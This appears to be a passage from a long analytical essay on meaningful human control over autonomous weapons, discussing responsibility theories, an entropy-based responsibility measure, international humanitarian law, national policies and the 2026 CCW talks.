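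The ranking is plausible if one must choose between killing civilians and violating the dignity of enemy soldiers. But it puts enemy soldiers second again, which Rosert and Sauer tried to change. Kahn also makes the choice easier than it would often be. Gamma can send bad soldiers, good soldiers or an autonomous machine, but apparently cannot use the machine's excellent sensors and have a person approve each attack. Where that option exists, it could protect the civilians without leaving the decision to kill enemy soldiers to software. Kahn's conclusion holds mainly where there is no time or no radio link for approval, which is also where the duty to protect one's own soldiers gives the strongest reason for autonomy.

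### Drones that wait for approval

Most arguments for automation support partly automated drones at least as well as fully autonomous ones. Partly automated drones can keep their users out of danger, take over dull work and carry good sensors. But they leave the targeting decision to a person, who may be angry, so Arkin's central claim applies only to weapons that select their own targets.

Shany and Shereshevsky conclude that their argument about the freedom to hold fire does not carry over directly to decision-support systems. A commander who follows the software's advice chooses to do so, usually because she thinks it is more accurate than she is. She can still show mercy, for example by accepting the label "launcher" but sparing the men beside it. Shany and Shereshevsky add that the formal ability to refuse is enough, because soldiers have always decided under pressure from comrades and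 superiors, and criminal law still holds them responsible.

This requirement is very easy to meet, since a commander who approves 200 targets an hour still has the formal ability to refuse each one. But Orwell held fire because he saw that the enemy soldier was holding up his trousers as he ran. A screen with a green box, a label and a score leaves out the details that might move someone to mercy. If the freedom to hold fire is to mean anything, the commander needs a view of the people she is about to kill and a few moments to look at them.

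Shany and Shereshevsky also count a person on the loop as having meaningful control, but they do not discuss how this changes the effect of a commander's hesitation. If an attack needs her approval, hesitating spares the enemy soldier, at least for the moment, whereas if it goes ahead unless she objects, he is killed while she hesitates.

Saxon's argument about speed applies almost unchanged to partly automated drones, because a person who must approve too quickly cannot use her judgement or learn from the case. The loss of skill may be just as serious with these drones, because finding and identifying targets are among the first tasks armies automate.

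The objections of Asaro, Heyns and Bernhard Koch apply in full only to weapons that kill without anyone's approval. If a commander looks at the vehicle and the two sleeping men and approves the strike, a human being has judged their case and knows that human beings will die. Sparrow's appeal to public revulsion likewise concerns weapons that select targets without human approval. These objections apply again if the commander approves strikes out of habit, without looking at them. She has then in effect decided only which kinds of target to attack, like someone who launches a Harpy, and she may not realize it.

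Terminal guidance is harder to classify. The commander has judged this particular target, but she can no longer call the drone off. A gunner can't call back a shell either, and few people think he loses his dignity by firing it. The comparison gets weaker the farther the drone flies on its own, and it fails if the software may pick another vehicle when it loses the first. The drone is then selecting a target that no person has judged, and the arguments against fully autonomous weapons apply.

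## Theories of human control and responsibility in targeting

A commander who approves strikes without looking at them is in the loop but controls very little. She lacks what campaigners and diplomats call *meaningful human control*, which means enough understanding, time and power over an attack to be responsible for it. The phrase won wide support before anyone had worked out exactly what it required, so engineers who wanted to design systems that allowed such control had little guidance.

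Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to supply the missing theory. They point out that a person can be present, and even cause the attack, without controlling it. She may play a trivial part, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on, or she may have real power over the weapon but misunderstand what it can do.

### Tracking and tracing

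Philosophers of free will have long asked when people control their actions well enough to deserve blame for them. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza answered that the process leading to the action must respond to reasons and be the person's own. A man with agoraphobia may know he ought to go out and help someone in the street but be unable to leave the house, because his phobia does not respond to reasons. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has made the toss her own method, so she is responsible for the result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon, its operators and their screens as parts of one such process.

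Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *tracking* condition requires the whole system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Drawing on Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, they explain this by how the system would behave if the facts were different. If there are children at the target, the system must detect them, and if there are none, it must not report any. Its behaviour must then change in the way its users have moral reason to want. A good record is not enough to meet the condition. They describe a program that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies correctly by using the background, because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

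An attack may fail the tracking condition even if the software correctly labels the object near the village as a launcher. If the training images showed launchers under trees and lorries on open roads, the software would have given a drilling truck in that spot the same label, and the munition would have hit the right vehicle by luck. An analyst who can recognise a drill corrects this fault, because the tracking condition applies to the whole system, including her. One can test for tracking by changing one fact in the scene at a time, such as replacing the launcher with a drill, having the goats pass early, or having the crew come out with their hands up. In each case, someone or something in the chain has to notice the change, and the attack has to stop.

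According to *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021), the *tracing* condition requires that a system's behaviour, capabilities and possible effects be traceable to a proper moral and technical understanding in at least one person who designs or interacts with it. The condition grew out of Fischer and Ravizza's demand that the process leading to an action be the agent's own, so that person must also recognise that others may hold her to account for what the system does.

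Responsibility can trace back to an earlier choice or to other people. A drunk driver who could not steer is still responsible because he could have declined the drink. Similarly, a pilot locked into a system that will not let him avoid a collision may be to blame for not checking it before take-off. But he has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if they did bad work that he could not have discovered, they are responsible.

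In the valley this understanding is split between the engineer and the commander. The engineer understands the score threshold but not the operation. The commander knows about the clinic and the helicopters but not what a score of 0.8 means or whether the software does worse at dawn. Tracing requires one person to have both moral and technical understanding, so the engineer and commander do not satisfy it together. The commander does not need to read code, but she does need to know what the software tends to mistake for a launcher, how often and in what light, and to accept before the strike that she will answer for it.

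Neither condition requires a person in the loop. Asaro, by contrast, wants a person to decide on each attack shortly before it begins. In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Devitt (2021) imagines a child walking into a building after a missile has been launched at it. A missile that detects the child and turns aside tracks human reasons better than one that flies on, although nobody intervenes in either case. Devitt compares shooting at a distance to archery. An expert controls the shot by sensing the wind and waiting for a lull, while a novice who shoots rashly lacks that control, however much he wants to hit. Terminal guidance could meet the same standard if the commander knows how the drone will behave after the link is lost.

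Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also allow a system to track the reasons of designers or legislators instead of the operator's. That may be sensible for preventing wrongful deaths, but it does not protect soldierly dignity. A drone could follow excellent reasons written down by a ministry and satisfy the tracing condition through a well-informed official, yet leave the analyst and the commander nothing to judge. An army that cares about their standing must also require the system to respond to the reasons of the soldiers who will have to answer for the attack.

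### The responsibility gap

Suppose the munition hits a drilling truck and kills its crew of three. The programmers had tested the software on thousands of images, but none showed that make of truck. The commander relied on the test results, much as she relies on those for a gunsight. The analyst had a few seconds and a poor picture. Everyone acted reasonably, and the software cannot be held responsible. This is a *responsibility gap*, which Veluwenkamp's *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022) defines as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

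One reply is that the responsibility has only moved to an earlier point. Heller's view that the real decision lies with whoever determined what the weapon would attack supports this reply, as does the case of the drunk driver. Someone who releases a weapon she does not understand can hardly plead afterwards that it surprised her. This reply identifies someone responsible when there was carelessness, but not when everyone took care. It also changes the accusation, because an officer who accepted a badly tested program is blamed for accepting it, which is a vaguer and usually lesser wrong than killing three drillers.

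Others deny that there is a responsibility gap to close, since some deaths in war have never been anyone's fault. Devitt notes that when the scene changes after a shot, people have mostly regarded the resulting deaths as terrible but not immoral, provided that whoever fired did the best they could with what they knew. That seems right for a single shot, but less so for software that an army uses every day. If the software mislabels one vehicle in 200 and the army acts on its labels 2,000 times, the army will attack about ten wrong vehicles. Nobody can know in advance which ten, but a court or parliament can ask whoever accepted the error rate why they did.

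The philosopher Sven Nyholm suggests thinking of people as supervisors who act together with the machine, so the analyst would be responsible for the joint work roughly as a team leader is. This view suits an analyst who has time to watch and authority to intervene, but not one who supervises in name only and risks being blamed for everything. Writers on automation call a person in that position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash.

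Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want a person's responsibility to match their ability and authority to control the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that criminal blame normally requires knowledge, intention and opportunity, so blaming people who lacked them is unfair and may fail in court. For a lieutenant at a screen, being made a scapegoat is probably a greater danger than the responsibility gap. Scapegoating also offends soldierly dignity, because answering for an attack is part of a soldier's standing only if he could have influenced it.

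### Orders given beforehand

A rival school no longer seeks human control of the weapon during the attack. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that "control" assumes machines with little autonomy and operators who micromanage them. Military doctrine distinguishes control, which concerns execution, from command, which includes authority, decisions, leadership and accountability. Many Western armies practise *mission command*, which goes back to the Prussian army. The commander states the purpose and limits of an operation and trusts subordinates to decide how to carry it out. Hepworth and colleagues want commanders to direct robots in a similar way.

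Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, asks how a commander could remain responsible for autonomous systems that act too fast, too slowly or in too great numbers for anyone to follow. She proposes an *advance control directive*, in which the commander would decide beforehand what the systems may do in those situations. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which a patient decides which treatments doctors may give her once she can no longer decide for herself. The commander would first practise with the systems in simulation, slowed down for a weapon that reacts in milliseconds and speeded up for an underwater drone on a long, uneventful patrol. As with a patient's consent, the directive would count as the commander's own decision only if she had the relevant facts, and not if her staff had shown her selected information to get her signature.

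For the valley, such a directive might let a munition attack anti-aircraft launchers between five and seven in the morning if both radar and camera confirm them, but never within 250 metres of a house. The commander can write it when she is rested and can consult a lawyer, which partly answers Saxon's complaint about judgement at machine speed. An inquiry would also have a document to work from. But the launcher in the village case stands 200 metres from the last houses, so the directive forbids the attack and the helicopters stay on the ground. If the commander writes 150 metres instead, the munition may strike while the woman with the goats is on the road, and the commander will have decided the woman's fate without knowing she exists.

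Devitt concedes much of this objection. Patients have signed care directives for more than forty years, and she cites extensive evidence that the directives often do not change the outcomes that matter. Illnesses change quickly, and few conversations beforehand are detailed enough to cover what happens. She also quotes the Prussian general Moltke as saying that no plan of operations extends with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force.

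According to *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023), the earlier people exercise control, the more time they have to think, but the less they know about the situation in which the weapon will act. In the Falklands War, for example, a detailed plan divided into phases nearly led the British to disaster at Goose Green.

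Devitt's earlier chapter gives an example of a case that orders can fail to cover. In Afghanistan, a little girl herding goats circled the sniper team of the American soldier Paul Scharre and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The law might have allowed the soldiers to shoot her, but they did not. A weapon with orders to attack anyone reporting the team's position could have killed her. A directive can exempt children once someone has thought of it, but there will always be other cases that nobody has anticipated.

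Devitt answers that armies can limit machines, so commanders may be able to plan at least some of the machines' functions acceptably, and that a machine will not deviate from the plan or from what it has authority to do. That is an advantage in the open sea or against incoming missiles, but part of the problem beside a village. Medical directives also rely on a relative and a doctor to interpret them at the bedside, when they know what has happened to the patient. Mission command likewise relies on a lieutenant who finds a school where the map shows a barn, changes the plan and takes responsibility for the change. Hepworth and colleagues themselves judge that several principles of mission command apply to machines only in some contexts.

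Directives therefore seem better as limits within which people keep deciding than as a substitute for their decisions. Van Diggelen and colleagues similarly recommend that people make as many of the moral decisions as they can in advance and keep the means to adjust them at the last minute. Where no late adjustment is possible, much depends on how loosely someone has described the target. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that people made before launch, whereas a mine triggered by the sound of a certain type of ship leaves more undecided. If a commander tells an uncrewed boat to neutralise whatever it classifies as a threat, it is hard to argue that she decided what it would attack.

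### Who decided?

These theories all assume that one can separate the person's part in an attack from the machine's. Scholars of science and technology, including Lucy Suchman and Donna Haraway, have questioned that assumption since the 1980s. In their view, people and machines change each other when people use machines, so autonomy belongs to the arrangement of both and not to either separately.

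The village case illustrates their point. A low score threshold fills the analyst's screen with false marks and a high one hides real launchers, so no setting is neutral. Her past approvals may have shaped the current version of the software as training data. After some months with it, she may have learned to look where the marks usually appear. The software has therefore already shaped her judgement when she passes the object on as a probable launcher.

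Some critics conclude that nobody can meaningfully control such a network, or at least not without giving up the speed for which the army bought it. An analyst has to trust the network's marks unless she opens the background data on every object, and then she works little faster than before. Better interfaces may ease this dilemma but will not remove it, because checking takes time.

The sceptical conclusion still goes too far, because people can have clear duties even when causes are hard to separate, provided that someone assigns the duties beforehand and supplies the means to carry them out. Nobody can say exactly how much the surgeon, the anaesthetist and the monitors each contributed to a successful operation, but hospital staff know whose job it was to count the swabs. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an analysis that divides the process from the political decision to go to war to the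 attack itself into 24 stages, with no single person making the moral decision. Armies have long experience of holding people responsible under such conditions. The critics are right, however, that an army does not restore control by adding one more person at the end of the chain.

### Measuring the person's share

Two engineers at Tel Aviv University have tried to put a number on the person's contribution. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has none. For a weapon that classifies objects and leaves the final choice to a person, they define her share of causal responsibility as

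Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Here Z is the outcome (attack or no attack) and Y is the machine's classification. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome before one knows anything about the case, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the classification. The person's share is 0 if the classification lets an outsider predict every outcome, and 1 if it does not help to predict the outcome at all.

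Suppose the machine advises attack half the time, and the analyst follows it in 95 of 100 cases, whichever way it advises. Attacks then also happen half the time, so H(Z) is one bit. Once the advice is known, the remaining uncertainty is

H(Z | Y) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.070 + 0.216 = 0.286

Her share is about 0.29. If she follows the advice in 99 of 100 cases, the same calculation gives about 0.08.

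Douer and Meyer then calculated the share for an ideally rational operator who knows exactly how good the machine is. If the machine's sensitivity, its ability to tell targets from other objects, is more than twice hers, her share falls below 20 per cent. At three times hers, it is close to zero. If the two are equally good, her share is 40 to 60 per cent, and if they are equally poor, it is 60 to 80 per cent. These figures hold even though she has the last word on every attack. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be misleading and futile.

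One of their results is more encouraging for the soldier. When the operator and the designers weigh the possible mistakes very differently, her share of responsibility rises again, in one calculation from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50, although the machine is three times as sensitive as she is. An operator who minds killing drillers far more than the designers did has reason to rely less on their software, so her judgement about which mistakes are worse can count even where her eyesight adds almost nothing.

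*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports a laboratory test in which the model's predictions correlated strongly with the responsibility participants actually took on and with how responsible they felt. People apparently notice when they have little influence, though experiments on automation bias suggest that they do not always use the influence they have.

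The measure is seriously flawed as a test of control because a person who checks the software's output and agrees with it gets a low score. If two analysts each follow the software in 99 of 100 cases, both score 0.08, even if one studies the video every time and finds the software nearly always right, while the other reads her messages and approves everything apart from an occasional slip. Only the careful analyst would stop the attacks if the software began to mistake drills for launchers, which is the difference the tracking condition is about. An analyst who ignored the screen and tossed a coin would get a perfect score of 1, because the formula gives higher scores to less predictable decisions, whether the unpredictability comes from judgement or chance.

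The score also depends on factors unrelated to how carefully she works. If the machine advises attack in only ten of 100 cases and she follows it as often as before, 95 times in 100, her share rises from 0.29 to about 0.49. The model assumes stable conditions, although people learn and get tired. It also leaves out time, so a person in the loop and a person on the loop can get the same score, even though hesitation spares the enemy soldier only when the person is in the loop.

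Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, accept that an average cannot show who was responsible for a single event, so they add two measures that can. The first compares three probability estimates: the one a person should have reached from all the evidence, the one she would have reached from the machine alone, and the one she would have reached from her own observation alone. If her evidence and the machine's lead to the same estimate, she scores 0.5, so agreement no longer reduces her share to almost nothing. The second rates how reasonable her action was, given how good or bad each outcome would be.

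In their worked example, the machine reports a target. The probability that the object is a target is 72 per cent given the machine's report alone, 1 per cent given the person's own observation alone, and 8 per cent given both. She refuses, but the object was in fact a target. By the first measure, she supplied 79 per cent of the information behind the decision, and by the second, her refusal was entirely reasonable.

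An inquiry into the drillers' deaths would learn more from these measures than from the average. But the investigators would have to establish what the analyst saw and how reliable her observations were. They would also have to assign values to a driller's death and to the survival of a launcher that could shoot down helicopters. Most of the moral disagreement would be about those values, which the formula takes as given.

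The average is still useful as a warning. An army that finds a share of 0.08 does not yet know whether its analysts are careful or inattentive, but it could find out by mixing images of known drilling trucks into their work and counting how many they catch.

### What people must decide, and how long they have

Tracking and tracing apply to the whole targeting cycle, so a good decision at the end cannot make up for an empty one earlier. Near the village, control would require people to settle at least the following:

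| Stage | What a person must decide | What would make the decision empty |
|---|---|---|
| Aims and orders | Which kinds of target, where and when, and what the weapon must never attack | The commander has never seen the software fail |
| Find | Where the software searches and what score puts a mark on the screen | Nobody in the brigade knows the threshold |
| Fix | Whether the evidence as a whole identifies a launcher | All the evidence comes through the same software |
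| Track | Whether the staff have watched long enough to know who is nearby | The display hides the surroundings |
| Target | Whether to attack at all, with which weapon, and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive | Refusing needs a written reason and approving does not |
| Engage | Whether the scene still matches the one the commander approved | Nobody can call the munition off, and nobody allowed for that beforehand |
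| Exploit and assess | What the munition hit, whom it harmed, who answers for it and whether to go on using the software | The record contains only the software's label |

No single person has to make all these decisions, but each decision needs someone who knows it is hers to make and has time to make it. Van Diggelen and colleagues' conditions of control include time to become aware of the situation and to decide, and a simple calculation shows how quickly an army can use up that time.

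Suppose one analyst reviews the objects nominated by eight drones, and each drone nominates 15 an hour. She must then review 120 objects an hour, which leaves 30 seconds for each decision if she works without interruption. In that time she can read the label, look at the picture and perhaps glance at a second sensor, but she can't wait to see who comes out of a house.

The work is also more uneven than the average suggests. If 12 of the 120 objects are doubtful and she gives each of them three minutes, they take 36 minutes, which leaves about 13 seconds for each of the other 108. If 24 are doubtful, they take 72 minutes, which is more than the whole hour and leaves no time for the other 96.

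The brigade could add analysts, but if a proper check takes four minutes, it would need eight, one for each drone, which would remove much of the saving in staff. It could raise the threshold so that fewer objects reach the screen, but it would then miss some real launchers. It could also accept that some objects will go unreviewed. The drones won't attack those objects if they must wait for approval, but they will if they are set to attack unless the analyst objects, even though nobody has judged the targets.

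## What law and official policy require

No treaty in force specifies how long an analyst must look at a target, or even requires an analyst. States negotiated the main rules on attacks in the 1970s, when they assumed that people would choose the targets. Lawyers now disagree about whether those rules require a person to make that choice.

### Duties in attack

The rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 48 sets out the duty of distinction. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians and disproportionate attacks. It also forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires.

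Article 57 also requires precautions, most of them from "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low. They may not launch an attack if they can expect the harm to be excessive. If a mistake about the target or the harm becomes apparent later, the attacker must cancel or suspend the attack.

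The United States, Israel, India and Türkiye have not joined the Protocol. Distinction and proportionality bind them anyway as customary law, although they can dispute the details.

In the valley, the staff verify the target by comparing the video with the previous night's radar signal. The commander takes a precaution by choosing a small warhead, and the crew can call off the munition if the mast turns out to be a drilling rig. If the munition searches for radars by itself, the commander has to check before launch. She can establish, for instance, that only air-defence radars transmit in that valley and that none of them is next to a house. But the duty to cancel an attack begins when a mistake becomes apparent, and a crew without video has no way to notice one.

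Under what seems the more faithful reading of Article 57, an army may not escape the duty to cancel an attack by choosing not to watch it, though one could also conclude that the duty never arises when no one is watching. The army must do everything *feasible* to verify the target, and watching is feasible if the munition has a camera and a working radio link. The law would then require a person to watch some attacks but not others. If the enemy jams every link, the commander has to decide whether she knows enough to launch at all.

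The analyst with eight drones to check and 13 seconds for each ordinary case may well do everything she can in that time. It is much harder to argue that the brigade did everything feasible, because it could have given her fewer drones.

### From precautions to human control

Lawyers who think the law already requires human control usually start from these duties. In a working paper from the University of Exeter, Sari (2026) divides the duty to verify a target into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the object's legal status, and singling out the particular object. A commander who releases a hunting munition can do much of the first three for a type of target, but she cannot single out an object because the munition has not found one yet. Sari argues that the duty concerns the actual person or object under attack, so nobody can fully meet it when activating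 the weapon.

That argument refutes the claim that a careful launch is enough, but it leaves open who must fulfil the duty that remains after launch. A person could do so by looking at what the munition has found. If software may do so on the commander's behalf, the duty continues after launch, but no human has to exercise judgement.

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), whose resolutions do not bind governments, relies more on proportionality than on distinction. It accepts that a well-designed autonomous weapon could comply with the duty of distinction, but argues that proportionality requires human judgement and at least minimal human control, because it depends on values and on how one interprets a particular situation. PACE also infers from the duty of precaution that the weapon's course of action must be predictable.

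This reasoning is strong near a village, where someone has to weigh harm to civilians against military advantage, but less so on the open sea, where there may be no civilians. A commander might also make this judgment beforehand, but would then know less about the circumstances of the attack, as with any advance directive.

Other lawyers reply that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not specify who or what must do it. They see no breach if software could one day do it as well as a staff officer. The article's wording counts somewhat against them, since "those who plan or decide" are people, and a machine cannot break the law. But this shows only that a person must answer for the analysis. Commanders already rely on sensors and other people's work, and no rule defines when that reliance becomes too great.

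Human rights law is another possible basis for requiring human control. It forbids arbitrary killing, and the UN Human Rights Committee said in 2018 that states should not put autonomous weapons into operation unless their use conforms with the right to life. In police work, officers may use lethal force only as a last resort, which seems to require a human to judge the person in front of them. In war, though, lawyers mostly decide whether a killing was arbitrary by applying the law of war, so the answer again depends on Article 57.

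Campaigners also cite the *Martens clause*, an old provision that protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers a case. The clause lets them present the philosophical objections about dignity as legal arguments. But governments disagree about whether the clause can prohibit a weapon without a further treaty.

The drafting of a possible new instrument shows that it is still unsettled whether existing law requires human control of autonomous weapons. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the chair revised the draft for the 2026 talks in Geneva by moving the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" from the part on existing law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. A government could accept the phrase there without conceding that the law already required human control.

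### Reviews before a weapon enters service

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The state conducts the review itself and need not publish the result. The United States has not joined the Protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

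In such a review of an autonomous munition, the reviewers might examine how often the software mistakes a drilling truck for a launcher, and whether a commander could confine the weapon to places where such mistakes would be rare. They could then approve it for the desert and forbid it near villages. Their decision would depend on test results, but software can change after the tests. If engineers retrain the recognition program in October with images from a new front, a review from March no longer fully describes the weapon.

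Governments tried and failed in 2026 to agree on when a modified weapon needs another review. France and the United States both listed the question as unresolved, according to the UN's unofficial transcript of the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Ireland regretted that the draft no longer included a passage on such reviews.

Article 36 requires reviewers to find out only whether an army can use the weapon lawfully. Even with better testing, they would not have to check whether the soldier at the screen would understand what she was approving, unless her misunderstanding would make the attacks unlawful.

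### American, British and German rules

The American rules are the most detailed. The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The requirement covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that a person has selected. Analysts were still arguing about the directive's definitions in 2026.

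The directive requires human judgment, which the Congressional Research Service explains as broad involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. *Command Responsibility* (2021) suggests that the United States may take "meaningful human control" to mean carrying out the commander's intent and keeping human judgment over force, while more hesitant states may take it to mean direct control of every action. A commander who sends a radar-hunting munition over a valley for a morning could satisfy the American requirement if she understands the weapon and has considered where it will be used.

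The directive requires tests to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and that it will otherwise break off or request operator input. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defence can waive that approval for urgent military need, and some categories are exempt, including certain supervised systems that defend bases and ships.

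Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt from senior approval, so a drone that waits for a person to press a button gets less senior scrutiny than one that chooses its own target. That makes sense if the person actually makes the decision. But if she approves 120 objects an hour, she may have too little time to decide, and the army may have avoided senior approval merely by requiring her to press a button.

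British policy uses a looser phrase. The Ministry of Defence announced in 2022 that weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement", which it said could mean supervising the weapon as it operates or setting its limits beforehand. "Involvement" is a weak word, because someone who enters the coordinates of a search area has been involved in the attack whether or not she thought about who lives there. But the policy covers a weapon's whole use, so officials have to ask whose involvement matters at each stage instead of only checking for someone at the final one.

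Germany has relied more on political declarations. The 2018 coalition agreement rejected autonomous weapons beyond human control and called for a worldwide ban. The 2021 agreement rejected lethal autonomous weapons that are *completely* beyond human control. The added word narrows the rejection, since hardly any weapon is completely beyond human control if someone has to launch it. Neither agreement was a law, and another coalition has governed since 2025. In the United Nations transcript from September 2026, Germany's delegate called the experts' compromise an excellent result, given the differences between governments, and did not say whether a future instrument should be binding.

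The Bundeswehr has turned to two German start-ups, Helsing and Stark, for loitering munitions. Helsing advertises its HX-2 as able to search for, re-identify and attack targets without a data link, and says a human operator stays "in or on the loop" for all critical decisions. That wording leaves open whether the operator must approve each attack. The purchases are consistent with Germany's rejection of weapons completely beyond human control, but whether a German soldier will approve every attack depends on how the Bundeswehr configures the munitions and on its orders.

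None of the three governments prohibits a weapon merely because no person approves each attack. The American wording comes closest to addressing soldierly dignity because it refers to human judgment, which soldiers exercise. But it leaves the hardest question, how much judgment is "appropriate", for the Pentagon to decide.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

Governments discuss common rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons. In 2023 the parties told a group of government experts to formulate elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems, but left open whether it would be binding. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

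The experts agreed for the first time on a description of autonomous weapons. According to a United Nations transcript from that day, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that the description depends on what a weapon can do, not on its main function or the purpose for which engineers designed it. A weapon fits the description if the people planning the attack name only a class of targets and the system determines which members of the class to attack. It does not fit if the planners have themselves picked out a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation.

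This distinction is useful for drones with terminal guidance. A commander who chooses the launcher under the trees has picked the target, even if the drone has to find it again after losing the link, whereas a drone that may attack any launcher in the valley selects its own target within a class. The Harpy also seems to fit the description.

The report requires human judgement and control in attacks to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and lists some measures for this. Italy's delegate noted that people may exercise control directly or indirectly. The chair added that people must be able to understand the weapon's use and its expected effects in different circumstances. Humans cannot transfer their responsibility to a machine.

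Negotiators also changed the order of the words, from "human judgement and control" in earlier drafts to "control and human judgment" in the final text, where "human" no longer clearly applies to control. According to another United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase creates no legal standard beyond existing law and does not require constant direct control.

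The experts also dropped a good deal of the draft text. The chair described the pattern of the last days in the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations could not accept "shall" in one paragraph because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" might have weakened existing duties, so he deleted the paragraph. Austria said it had dealt with manufacturing, among other things. Under the December 2025 draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), states were to refrain from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully.

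Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists further losses and attributes them to Russia and the United States, among others. References to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethical considerations, and design and development disappeared. Norway also regretted the loss of a requirement that a human authorise material changes to a weapon's mission or targets, and Brazil regretted the loss of the prohibition of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit.

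Limits on where, when and against what a weapon may operate fared little better:

| Matter | Earlier drafts | Adopted elements, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human part | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment", exercised directly or indirectly |
| Area, duration and number of attacks | Limits on all three in December 2025 | Apparently no specific limits |
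| Types of target | Only objects that are military by nature, in December 2025 | No such restriction, and no ban on targeting people |
| Predictability and traceability | Required in July 2026 | Removed |

The entry on area and duration is an inference. Delegates who described the adopted text a week later mentioned no such limits, and Maat for Peace, a campaign group, was still asking for limits on time, area and type of target. The Red Cross complained at the same meeting that the report restated general principles without turning them into specific guidance for those who develop and use the weapons.

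An army could therefore accept the September elements and still send a munition over a wide area for a long time, if it maintained that its commander had exercised judgement at launch. Existing law might forbid the particular attack, but the elements would add little to help anyone decide whether it did.

### Two more years

A week-long Review Conference in Geneva discussed the matter and ended on 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations, but the conference agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, according to the Associated Press report *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, carried by WFTV. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that delegates avoided the word "negotiate" because some objected to it. The experts will meet in 2027 and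 2028 and then recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. The convention works by consensus, so one government can block such a protocol.

Russia considers existing law sufficient and fully applicable. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting in September that he saw no convincing argument for preventive restrictions and that autonomous weapons had advantages that could reduce harm. Russia accepts that human control is important for complying with the law but wants each state to decide how to exercise it, which leaves very little for an international rule to cover. Diplomats told the Greek outlet Infocom that Russia also raised procedural objections in November that led to the cancellation of some formal sessions.

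The United States also opposed a binding agreement, but in September its delegates praised the agreed description of autonomous weapons and the passages on human judgement. They wanted several more years to work out how existing rules apply, with subgroups on legal and technical points, and proposed that states voluntarily tell one another how they carry out their duties. This work would be useful, since the experts had not settled when a modified weapon needs another review, but it would leave each state's practice unrestricted in the meantime.

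Of the objections to a quick treaty, Singapore's deserves the most attention. Its delegate called a binding treaty the gold standard but said a premature one would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons refused to join. India asked governments not to stigmatise new technology or impede legitimate research.

Supporters of a treaty answer that talks have gone on for more than a decade without producing one. Austria warned that differing national interpretations could undermine international law, and New Zealand wanted lasting common obligations. By early September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. During the November conference, more than 95 countries supported a treaty, according to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups. In a joint statement before the conference,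 Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots had asked for a protocol within one year, arguing that armies were already testing and deploying the weapons and would find it harder to give them up later.

Military powers do not all hold the same position on a binding law. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of a report in The Guardian, lists Britain, France and Germany as opponents. But France's delegate had told the preparatory meeting that the new mandate could be for negotiations. Britain and Germany had asked for further work without committing themselves either way, which may have been a polite form of opposition.

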